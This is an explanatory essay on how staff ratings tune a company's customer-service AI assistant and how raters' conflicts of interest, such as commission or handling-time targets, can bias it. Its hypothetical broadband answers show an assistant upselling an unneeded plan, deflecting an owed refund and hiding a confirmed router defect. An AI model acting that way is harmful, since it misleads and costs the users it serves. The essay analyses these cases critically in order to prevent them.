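# Conflicts of interest when company staff rate their own company's assistant

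## How staff ratings train a company's assistant

Many companies now answer customers through an AI assistant, a program built on a large language model that handles refunds, bookings, bills and complaints in ordinary language. A general-purpose model isn't fitted to any one company's standard for a good answer, so the company tunes it. A common way to do this is to show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. These people are often staff raters, employees or contractors of the company who judge its assistant's answers.

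A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as a bonus or a sales target, could distort a judgment owed to someone else, whether or not it does. When a customer asks how to cancel a subscription, a rater whose team gets credit for every customer who stays may slightly prefer an answer that opens with a discount, even though the customer wants to cancel. An interested rater is anyone who stands to gain or lose by which answer wins, whether in pay, targets, reputation or loyalty. The worry is that the ratings, and later the assistant's answers, will show company-favouring bias, a systematic tendency to favour the company's gain at the user's expense.

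No published study appears to have compared staff and customer ratings of the same company's assistant and measured how the difference affected a trained model. The training method is well documented, and a few companies have described how they use staff ratings. Most of the evidence on how having a stake in the outcome affects judgment comes from other professions and applies to assistants only by analogy.

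### From a preference pair to a changed assistant

The assistant is trained on preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work follows. The researchers' employer, OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores to adjust the assistant.

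When several people rate the same answers, someone also has to combine their ratings, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate step of the pipeline. Ouyang's team mostly skipped it. To save money, they had a single contractor label most comparisons, so no other rater could outvote a biased judgment on those.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer a score. What ties scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952 that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on this kind of training, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If answer A has score $s_A$ and answer B has score $s_B$, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

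$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Suppose a broadband customer asks how to cancel. Answer A gives the steps and the end date, while answer B first offers three months at half price. The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. For this gap of 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the probability would be 0.5, and with a gap of 2 it would be 0.88. Adding ten to both scores would not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

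Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each pair, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.31; if the rater picked B, it is 1.31, and the scores move further. If 73 of 100 ratings of this pair favor A, the total penalty is smallest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. Because the ratings record each choice but not the reason for it, the model scores those answers by whatever features the winning answers tended to share, which might be clarity, a mention of the discount, or both.

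Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the "preferred" answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen, not correct in any absolute sense. If both answers to a question about cancelling open with an offer, the rater can only say which offer is better worded.

In the last stage the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. On its own this would drag the assistant into strange territory where the reward model's scores mean little, so the trainers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

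$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the assistant under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. The procedure has a large effect for the amount of human work it takes. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

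### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a company can leave out the separate reward model altogether. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. The best possible assistant takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this gives the score in terms of the assistant:

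$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it cancels, because it is the same for any two answers to the same prompt and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. The remaining penalty depends on the preference pairs and on the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

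With $\beta = 0.1$ in the broadband example, training that doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of B gives an implied score gap of only 0.14. The predicted preference for A is then 53%. Reaching 73% requires changing the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. The change per word fragment can still be small, because an answer's probability is the product of its fragments' probabilities. In a 200-fragment answer, raising each by about 5% is enough.

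In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as one of several interchangeable optimisers in current training. He also notes that DPO's penalty depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can make the chosen answer less likely as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes using DPO to train the model that makes the final decision on each answer in a deployed customer service system. This brought accuracy on one test set to 90.5%.

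DPO uses no separate reward model, but it trains on the same rated pairs, so bias in the ratings can still affect the assistant. An auditor can test a separate reward model by having it score sample answers. After DPO, the auditor has to work out the implied scores by comparing the tuned assistant with the starting model, so the company must have kept a copy of that model.

### Who rates, and why companies use their own people

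Current rating tools are designed with in-house raters in mind. AWS's *Private workforce* describes a service from Amazon's cloud division in which the customer picks a group of workers, such as its own employees or subject experts from its industry. Microsoft's *Set up human evaluation for your agents (preview)* lists the reviewers as peers, data scientists or compliance team members. They type in a question, read the answer and fill in a form, so they act as both customer and judge. The stored record lists the time, the prompt, the answer, the form's questions and the reviewer's replies. It has no listed field for the reviewer's identity or department, so a company that wants to compare, say, compliance staff with product staff would have to record that some other way.

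Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*, which covers another widely used platform, describes three sources of feedback. Developers mark examples while they build. Domain experts define what a high-quality answer looks like and align automated judges (language models that grade other models' answers) with "your business requirements". End users' feedback helps identify problem queries and preserve successful interactions. People inside the company therefore set the standard for a good answer.

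Product specialists can shape an assistant without rating pairs. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a service for adapting models to an organisation's own tasks, lets a company designate up to ten "model makers". These are subject experts from departments such as marketing, finance or legal, who steer the model mainly through examples and success criteria. Published cases of salespeople rating a sales assistant are harder to find, though nothing in these tools would stop salespeople from doing so.

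Staff at AI firms also influence the assistant when contractors do the rating. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for agreeing with them on a test task, wrote the labelling instructions, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They concluded that the model was aligned to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's, as well as to the contractors'.

The case for using staff is strong because they know the company's policies, including the unwritten ones. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this knowledge helps. The study compared large general models working from a prompt with a small model trained on the logged actions of support operators at T-Tech, who handle tasks such as credit requests and account checks. The best large model picked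 the right type of next action 48% of the time, and the small model did so 79% of the time.

Confidentiality is another reason to use staff as raters. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) discusses the digital bank Nubank, where support conversations involve balances, transactions and home addresses, and are therefore subject to privacy and regulatory constraints. Employees already have access to such data, while an outside rating firm would need permission or a copy with personal details removed.

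Cost is another reason to use staff as raters. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 with a data vendor as small, and says it runs for perhaps six weeks and that much of the early data is unusable. Support agents are already on the payroll and read these conversations all day.

Whether staff are the right raters depends on what the company wants the ratings for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases from raters who supply independent evidence about some fact. A support agent is an excellent rater of the first kind when the question is "Which best fits company policy?" Whether an answer served the customer is a fact about someone else, and the agent is one of several sources of evidence about it. A company can draw wrong conclusions if it collects ratings for the first purpose and then uses them for the second. Lambert's lecture lists as an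 open question in the field whether workplace labels transfer to end users at all.

### Airbnb's pilot

The fullest public account of support staff training their company's assistant comes from Airbnb. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 40 support agents who served customers in the United States over a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. The assistant looked up relevant policies and past cases, drafted two replies and showed them to the agent in random order. The agent then decided what to send the customer.

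On each rated case the agent gave four kinds of annotation:

- which reply was better, and whether slightly, clearly or significantly so;
- whether the agent would adopt the reply, with reasons in free text;
- whether each document that the system had retrieved was relevant;
- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unwritten practice that the agent had relied on.

The pilot gathered annotations from more than 5,000 cases, about eleven per agent per day on top of normal work. The median times for the four steps add up to a little under six minutes a case, so at that pace rating would take roughly an hour a day, though some cases took far longer. Even so, Zhao and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as productive as those who did no rating.

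Before training, the team used a language model as a judge to filter the annotations, removing 34.5% of the examples meant for the reply-writing model. The team then tuned that model with ORPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need a frozen reference copy of the model. Updates that had taken three months now took weeks.

| Measure | Before | Tuned on ratings collected offline | Tuned on agents' live ratings |
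|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources that humans cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In direct comparisons, human annotators preferred the tuned model's replies 60% of the time and the old model's 33%, and agents' adoption of its drafts rose by 4.5%. The live ratings don't account for all of the improvement, since tuning on the older, offline ratings alone had already produced 0.033 of the total 0.055 rise in helpfulness.

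An appendix defines the table's "helpfulness" score as the likelihood that internal domain experts, such as support agents, would prefer the reply. Half of the score comes from an evaluator model trained on staff preference pairs, in effect a reward model used for scoring, and half from GPT-4 under seven prompts that express Airbnb's own criteria. Each half agrees with the company's experts about 80% of the time. So the pilot shows convincingly that agents' ratings can make an assistant's replies more appealing to agents and other in-house experts. That is a sensible goal for a tool that drafts replies for agents, but the score doesn't measure what guests and hosts thought.

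One of the pilot's side experiments shows that a model can improve on what raters like while getting worse at something they are not rewarding at the time. Training only on pairs with a clear winner raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the replies that agents had also adopted, the citation score rose to 0.137 and helpfulness fell to 0.718. Nothing suggests that self-interest played a part in these results.

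The pilot also included a quality check, in which human experts and a language model looked for contradictions between an agent's annotations and the reply the agent then sent. Neither the experts nor the model saw the agents' labels. An agent who marked reply A as better but sent B counted as a mismatch, as did one who called a policy document irrelevant but then used it to advise the customer. By this measure, agreement on the preference step was 0.832, compared with 0.635 under the older offline system, and agreement on document relevance was 0.923, compared with 0.436.

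This tests consistency. It catches carelessness, fatigue and misread instructions, which are probably the most common faults in rating work, but it cannot catch a consistent bias. For example, an agent who thinks travel credit is a better remedy than a cash refund will prefer the draft that offers credit, adopt it, send it and score perfectly. A test of independence would need an outside comparison, such as judgments of the same pairs by a rater who has no stake in the outcome and does not report to anyone who does.

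Airbnb's account contains no customer ratings, and it mentions customer satisfaction only once, in a list of measures for future work. It also omits how the company paid the 40 agents, what targets they had, and whether either was tied to refunds or case closures. Incentives appear only as a suggestion for keeping annotation quality high. There is therefore no basis for calling these agents either interested or independent raters. The pilot is an example of competent, ordinary practice, in which nobody seems to have thought it necessary to ask whether raters have a conflict of interest.

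### Where customers enter the process

At T-Tech, operators either accepted the system's suggested action or corrected it, and these verdicts trained a "critic", a model that decides which actions the system may carry out alone. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejections over four days and estimated that 37.2% reflected the operator's own preferences or optional steps rather than errors by the system. The training data did not distinguish these rejections from corrections of errors. T-Tech also had operators judge whether the automated service resolved customers' problems, without telling them which system had handled each case. This blind grading prevents favouritism towards the new system, but it does not correct for any shared view among operators of what counts as a good resolution.

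Nubank has customers rate its assistant as the last step. First, domain experts refine the assistant's instructions, and automated judges grade the results, but only once the human raters who set the judges' standard agree with one another well enough. A new version then goes live for some customers while others keep the old one, and Gupta and colleagues compare the scores customers give straight after the conversation. For the assistant that handles card deliveries, customers' net recommendation score rose by 37 percentage points over earlier versions. Companies can game these scores too. Gupta's team note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and frustrated users to humans, which leaves the assistant with the easy ones.

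Breaking customers' ratings down by type of problem can show differences that an overall average hides. *CARE* (2026), on a support model for food delivery, compares customers' satisfaction with the new model and with the one it was to replace. In one test period the new model scored 5.87 points higher on complaints about food quality and 4.33 higher on late deliveries, but 3.29 lower on refunds and compensation. Each figure is based on a small number of ratings, and *CARE* presents the differences as only indicative. Still, refunds are the category where what the customer gains comes most directly from the company's money, and a company that collected ratings only from its own staff would not have had this figure.

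## Where the interests of raters, company and users diverge

On most questions, a company, its staff and its customers want the same answer. If someone asks how to restart a router, everyone gains from clear instructions, and it hardly matters who rates them. The company's and the customer's interests conflict over refunds, because the company pays every dollar the customer gets back. To get ratings it can trust, a company has to know in advance which questions involve such a conflict and which of its raters gain from one answer over the other.

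### A cheaper plan, an owed refund and a known defect

Three cases from an imaginary broadband company show how the interests of raters, the company and users diverge. In the first, a couple who stream video and work from home ask which plan they need. Their use never goes above 60 megabits per second. The company sells a 100-megabit plan for $30 a month and a 500-megabit plan for $50. Answer A recommends the $30 plan and mentions what the larger one would add. Answer B recommends the $50 plan as a great choice for working from home. Answer B is an example of upselling, which means steering a user to a more expensive or additional product. Following it would cost the couple an extra $240 a year for capacity they never use.

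The company may legitimately limit its assistant to discussing its own plans, just as a shop isn't expected to advertise a rival's lower price. The assistant may also describe the $50 plan and explain who needs it. But it goes too far if it hides the $30 plan or suggests that plan wouldn't be enough, because the couple would then choose based on a false belief about their own needs. Answer B doesn't quite do either, and every word of it could be true, which makes this the hardest of the three cases.

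Another customer cancelled with the required notice, but the company still charged $50 for the following month. Under its own terms, it owes a refund. Answer A confirms this and starts the refund. Answer B explains how billing cycles work and suggests waiting for the next statement. This is deflection, because it ends the request without resolving it or passing it to someone who can. The company may verify the customer's identity, state its refund policy and refuse refunds the policy doesn't grant. It may also offer $60 of credit instead, as long as it makes clear that the customer can take the $50 in cash. But it has no legitimate interest in keeping money it owes, so it can't defend an answer whose only advantage is that fewer customers claim refunds.

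For example, a company's router drops its connection after a software update. The company's engineers have confirmed the fault, and customers who ask get a free replacement. A customer writes that the connection fails several times a day. Answer A mentions the fault and offers the replacement, while answer B suggests moving the router away from thick walls and, if that doesn't help, buying a $90 signal booster. A company may reasonably keep quiet about a fault it only suspects, ask which model the customer has, and withhold technical details that would help an attacker. But these reasons don't justify answer B once the engineers have confirmed a fault that matches the customer's symptoms.

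### Listing the conflicts before the rating starts

A conflict of interest arises from a rater's position, so a company can list its conflicts before anyone has rated anything. It can take the common types of question from its support logs and write down, for each one, which answer serves the user best, which earns or saves the company the most, and which helps each group of raters. Pay plans and targets are already written down, but the company will have to ask staff about loyalty and reputation, for instance about who approved the router. There is a conflict wherever a rater gains from an answer that isn't the best one for the user.

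| Rater | What the rater gains | Question | Likely lean | Honest reason for the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson on commission | A share of each sale | Which plan do we need? | Towards the $50 plan | Some customers outgrow a small plan and complain |
| Support agent with a target for handling time | Credit for short conversations | Why did you charge me after I cancelled? | Towards whatever ends the conversation soonest | Customers like short answers too |
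| Product manager in charge of the router | Reputation, and no costly recall | Why does my connection keep dropping? | Towards blaming the customer's home or settings | Walls and distance do weaken a signal |
| Installation engineer | Continued demand for skilled visits | Can I fit the new socket myself? | Towards booking an engineer | Some customers would damage the line |

The biases in the table are predictions based on incentives. Evidence from other professions gives good reason to expect them, but the table does not show how large they would be.

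Raters' interests don't all favour the company. For a support agent, the quickest way to end an argument about a charge may be to grant a refund the company doesn't owe. A salesperson can earn commission on a plan the customer drops a month later, leaving the company with the cost of the sale and an annoyed former customer. Because such interests can lead raters to work against their employer as well as the user, the company has a selfish reason to list them.

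The installation engineer's ratings are hard to interpret for a different reason: an engineer who favors answers that tell users to hire a professional may be protecting the trade, or may know better than anyone what goes wrong when amateurs try. The same is true of a lawyer rating legal answers. The company can't settle the matter by asking the raters, who may sincerely believe they are preventing mistakes while also being influenced by self-interest.

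Listing conflicts by question makes more sense than declaring whole departments unfit. A salesperson on commission has an obvious stake in the question about plans but perhaps none in the one about changing a password. The list should also cover people who never rate answers. If the product manager writes rating instructions that reward answers that "start with the customer's own set-up", raters with no stake in the router will still choose answer B, which serves the product manager's interest.

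### Conflict, mistake, ignorance and disagreement

A rater may prefer answer B because of a conflict of interest, but also because they misread the question, didn't know about the defect, or considered it and honestly disagreed. These causes need different remedies. A single rating isn't enough to identify the cause, but several sometimes are, because different causes should produce different patterns.

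A tired rater's mistakes tend to fall in both directions, and the rater will often change the answer on a second look. Ignorance can push ratings in one direction, but the effect should disappear when raters learn the missing fact. If support agents prefer the advice about thick walls but switch after seeing the engineers' notice, they hadn't known what it said. Honest disagreement remains even when raters know the facts. Some customers who ask to cancel would be glad to hear about three months at half price and others would find it irritating, so sensible raters with nothing to gain can differ over which answer is better. Bias from a personal stake also remains when raters know the facts, but it follows the incentive and should shrink when the incentive is removed.

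Suppose 100 salespeople on commission and 100 salaried colleagues with the same training rate the two answers about the plan. If 62 of the salespeople and 60 of the colleagues choose the $50 plan, commission explains very little, and their shared training is a likelier cause. If only 35 of the colleagues choose it, chance alone is unlikely to produce the gap, and commission becomes the leading explanation. That still wouldn't prove commission is the cause, because people who take commission jobs may already have believed in bigger plans. A better test would compare the same salespeople with and without commission on the products they rate.

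The causes, ignorance and self-interest, are also linked. A sales course that covers only the more expensive plans leaves staff ignorant of the cheaper ones, but the company's interest in selling the expensive plans shaped the course. In the defect case, the people who know the most about the router built it and have the most to lose from the truth. A company that picks raters for their knowledge will therefore often pick people with a large stake in the answer.

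### What staff can speak for

Even if staff had no stake in the results, it would still be unclear whether they are the right people to ask. Coyne describes three roles a rater can have, which are extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and holding authority, and each requires different qualifications.

The best rater for extension most reliably reproduces what the designers would have chosen, and designers have no reason to defer to a rating they think is wrong. Staff suit this role well, and Coyne gives two reasons why a company may want raters to fill it. First, the way an assistant talks affects the company's reputation, so the choice between a chatty and a formal tone is largely up to the company. Second, if raters only carry out the company's judgment, it is clear who is responsible for the result.

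Raters who supply evidence give the designers a reason to change their minds. The qualifications raters need depend on the subject of the evidence. Whether a 100-megabit plan can carry two video calls is a technical fact, on which a network engineer's opinion is worth more than a passer-by's. Whether customers mind hearing about a discount before the steps for cancelling is a fact about other people's preferences. Coyne allows finding that out by asking either people who are good at detecting the community's views or a representative sample of the community.

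Staff can sometimes be good detectors, and a support agent who reads dozens of complaints a day may well be one. But support agents don't hear from customers who give up without complaining. Having a stake in the outcome weakens staff's evidence further. A salesperson's opinion that the couple need the $50 plan is still some evidence, but the designers should give it less weight than the same opinion from someone who earns nothing from the sale.

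Raters with authority give the designers reasons to act because of whom they represent, not what they know, much as a legislature's vote counts whether or not the legislators found the correct answer. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the population and that the organisation consent to their having this authority. Coyne has the general public in mind. For one company's assistant, the relevant population is presumably its users, and a group of employees chosen by the company doesn't represent them.

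Coyne argues that raters can have authority over the people who designed the rating work and pay for it, just as governments set up agencies and then let them decide independently. A company could do something similar with a randomly chosen panel of customers. It would be much harder with employees, whose promotions the company controls, and even employees with perfect job security would not be the users' representatives.

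Raters' different roles call for different checks. Comparing their ratings with the designers' own "correct" answers suits raters acting as an extension of the designers. Measuring how often raters agree with one another suits that role and questions of fact. Coyne considers both checks unsuitable for preferences and for raters acting as an authority, where the ratings may need to record disagreement. If 30% of customers welcome the discount offer and 70% don't, a majority vote records only "no".

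Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of the ratings. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, since picking raters for their agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority needs. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the designers want the assistant to track some independent fact, such as whether the cheaper plan is enough. In that case, the raters who best carry out the designers' wishes are those who best judge that fact. A company that sincerely wants to serve its customers should therefore choose raters who know what customers need, even if they are less attuned to the company's own views.

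Vague instructions also cause problems. The contractors who rated answers for Ouyang's team at OpenAI had to ensure that the answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or the community's standards. That uncertainty also lets a rater with a stake in the result favor their own interests without feeling dishonest. A salesperson, for example, can read "helpful" as "helps the customer get a better connection" and choose the $50 plan.

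Coyne also warns about companies that publicly misdescribe the role their experts play. A company might announce that independent experts chose its assistant's answers, even though it had picked the experts because they agreed with it and overruled them when they didn't. The experts would then seem to share responsibility for the company's own judgment.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the rating into separate dimensions and having each one rated by people in the role that suits it. For the couple's question, trained staff could rate the tone, a network engineer without a sales target could judge whether 100 megabits is enough, and customers could say whether the mention of the larger plan felt like pressure. Combining the three scores is difficult, because a company that gives tone most of the weight can still end up with a charming assistant that oversells. Coyne acknowledges that the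 weighting is unresolved and suggests asking, as with the ratings, whose judgment it should reflect.

### What AI developers let a business do

Many companies build their assistants on a model from an AI company, which may limit what a business can have the model do to users. OpenAI publishes its intended limits in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) introduced the current version, which centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. A "developer" here is a business that builds on the model, such as the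 broadband company.

An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sets out the order of authority in more detail. A developer's instruction overrides a conflicting one from a user, unless a higher rule from OpenAI forbids it. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of the developer's instructions and that users and developers may have different goals. It also lists red lines for all deployments, including a ban on using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

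Under these rules, the broadband company can tell its assistant to discuss only the company's own plans. Telling it to claim that the $30 plan can't handle video calls would conflict with honesty, and arguably with the ban on manipulation. The order of authority by itself doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the company merely tells it to present the $50 plan first.

OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" because it trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will do worse in an open market. That is plausible for restrictions that users notice, such as an assistant that refuses to discuss cancellations. It is less convincing for upselling. A couple who buy a larger internet plan than they need get a fast connection and may never learn that they overpaid, so they have no reason to leave. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour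 in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it.

Staff ratings can also create a bias that the Model Spec's order of authority does not address, because that order ranks instructions. A model trained on salespeople's preferences can learn from the preference pairs to recommend the more expensive plan, even if the company never writes that instruction. A higher rule then has no instruction to override. The Model Spec can still serve as a standard for judging the tuned assistant's answers. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the document as a target to train towards and evaluate against, and does not claim that the company's models already meet it perfectly.

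Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. His main criticism of OpenAI's new text is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. A rater would want guidance on an answer like Answer B in the couple's case, which is entirely true but still bad for the couple.

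In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, not just what they appear to want at that moment. The model must not treat its guess as a decision the user has already made. A company could adapt this for its raters by asking, "Which answer would this customer prefer after learning everything the company knows about the two plans?" The question would make the $240 hard to overlook, but a rater on commission would still be guessing which answer the customer would prefer.

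### Whether the company owes its users loyalty

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developers of some assistants owe their users more than a duty not to mislead them. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgment over the important interests of someone who depends on them and can't easily check their work. Lange argues that developers of assistants that people use over long periods are in this position. They control the assistant's training, persona and memory, while users can't inspect any of these and rely on the assistant more over time.

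Lange derives four duties from this relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of loyalty, which bears most directly on ratings, forbids developers to put their own or a third party's interests ahead of the user's. It falls on whoever has the relevant control, so a company that tunes a supplier's model on its own staff's ratings would owe users this duty in that training. Lange objects to decisions that sacrifice the user's interests for the developer's, but not to profit or to developers considering commercial factors.

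The argument is strict because it doesn't depend on anyone being harmed. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from has breached her duty even if the investment does well. The beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that conflict and didn't get one. By the same reasoning, if salespeople on commission rate the answers about plans, the company has failed its users even if every rating is fair. Many people will find this too strict, since the couple care about the recommendation they get. One reason for the strictness is that neither the couple nor the company can easily tell a fair rating from a biased one by looking at it.

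Lange separates three kinds of measure that a developer might optimise. Signals that track the user's benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction scores track that benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the developer knows where the scores mislead and leaves the fault alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. The conflict proper arises with measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue.

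Lange's distinction between metrics also applies fairly well to ratings. An independent rater's judgment of whether the customer got the refund tracks the user's benefit. A score the customer gives right after the chat is a stand-in for that benefit, since the customer may not yet know whether the money will arrive. A preference from a rater with a target for keeping customers is close to a retention metric, even though it goes into the training data as a judgment of quality.

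According to Lange, fiduciary practice deals with conflicts of interest in a fixed order. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that the interest doesn't shape the judgment. If that fails too, it must stop the activity. To neutralise conflicts, Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those whose decisions affect users, having independent reviewers examine training and evaluation, recording the grounds for decisions, and making identifiable people accountable for them.

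Lange thinks conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise in AI assistants than in financial advisers. An adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, whereas a commercial assistant's engagement metric is closely tied to what its training optimises. Staff ratings have a similar weakness, because the training data records only which response a salesperson chose, and nobody can remove the influence of their commission afterwards.

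A company can eliminate its raters' conflict of interest more easily than its own. The broadband company can give the plan questions to raters who don't earn commission, or stop paying commission on the products that its salespeople rate. It will still have an interest in selling the $50 plan, so it has to counteract that interest, for example by having someone outside the sales organisation approve the rating instructions. If it can't find suitable raters or reviewers, it can stop training the assistant on plan recommendations and have it show a fixed table of speeds, prices and typical uses.

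One objection is that an assistant on the company's website, under the company's name, need not put the customer first, because everyone knows it works for the company. A shop assistant likewise owes loyalty to the shop, and customers allow for that.

Lange accepts that control over someone's interests isn't enough to create a fiduciary duty, or every employer would owe one to every employee. The developer must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on that. But Lange argues that a developer can give this undertaking through design, by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive to and concerned for the user, and that fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even when the contract disclaims them. Lange notes that Easterbrook and Fischel instead regard fiduciary duties as default terms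 of a contract, which gives a company more room to exclude them.

In Lange's account, the strength of the undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much it invites users to disclose and personalise, and how long it expects them to keep using it. A single chat about a $50 charge scores low on all three. The objection therefore succeeds for much ordinary customer service, where the company is probably not a fiduciary. The case for a fiduciary duty is stronger when an assistant offers to find the right plan, remembers the household's habits and returns each year with advice.

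A notice reading "This assistant works for the broadband company" wouldn't necessarily change that. Lange predicts that a similar warning, that an assistant tends to flatter its users, will fail when it matters because people will forget it or assume the current exchange is an exception. But this is only a prediction, and a notice about whom the assistant works for is easier to remember than one about flattery.

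The objection also matters only for the couple choosing a plan. The company owes the customer with the wrongful charge $50 under its own terms, whichever side the assistant takes, and the customer with the faulty router needs only honesty about a fault the company has confirmed. If the assistant is openly a salesperson, the couple can expect true statements from it, which answer B provides. If the company has invited them to treat the assistant as their adviser, they can expect answer A, and the company shouldn't let people who earn commission on B choose between the two answers.

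## Whether a personal stake changes people's judgments

A salesperson on commission has a reason to choose the answer that recommends the $50 plan, but may not choose it more often than a salaried colleague would. One label among thousands has almost no effect on anyone's pay, and most raters presumably try to be fair. No study of an AI assistant settles whether a personal stake affects ratings anyway, so the closest evidence is about accountants, financial advisers, insurance agents and the panels that companies use to test new products.

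### Experts and users rating the same AI answers

Several research teams have asked experts and ordinary users to rate the same AI answers. Their comparisons show how much raters can disagree even when they have no financial stake. They can't show how a commission would affect ratings, because the two groups differ in what they know rather than in what they stand to earn.

For *Substance over Style* (2025), 31 people each held five conversations with AI coaches and answered 19 questions about each. Three experts then read all 155 transcripts and answered the same questions on the same scale. Experts and users showed low to moderate agreement, though they agreed more with each other than either group did with an automated judge.

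Users may also miss what experts consider most important. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers chatbots' advice on abuse carried out through technology. Participants rated how confident they would feel following each answer and how difficult that would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the 22 answers that experts called perfect and the rest, though with so few perfect answers, the study could have missed a modest difference. Their ratings did differ significantly between chatbots, so they were not rating at random and may have been responding to how easy the advice was to follow.

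A company could borrow the design of *What Users Cannot See* (2026). About three lay raters judged whether specific behaviours were present in each of 90 AI replies to people seeking emotional support, and the researchers compared the majority's verdict with that of two clinically trained raters. Replacing the clinicians with commissioned and salaried staff would produce something close to the missing study.

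In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users rated answers written by therapists and by language models. The therapists had a stake in the comparison because it involved their own profession, but like the users, they found the models' answers clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. Most participants had trouble telling who had written what, so professional loyalty would have had little chance to affect their ratings. Those who guessed correctly still rated the models higher, but they guessed only after they had finished rating. The therapists remained reluctant to recommend a language model for anything beyond general information, which may reflect self-interest or sound clinical judgment.

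Hiding who wrote each answer does less to reduce bias when a company's staff rate its own assistant, because the content can still reveal which answer benefits them. A salesperson comparing two answers about broadband plans can favor the one that recommends the plan they earn commission on, even without knowing who wrote it.

### Hired to take a side, then asked to be fair

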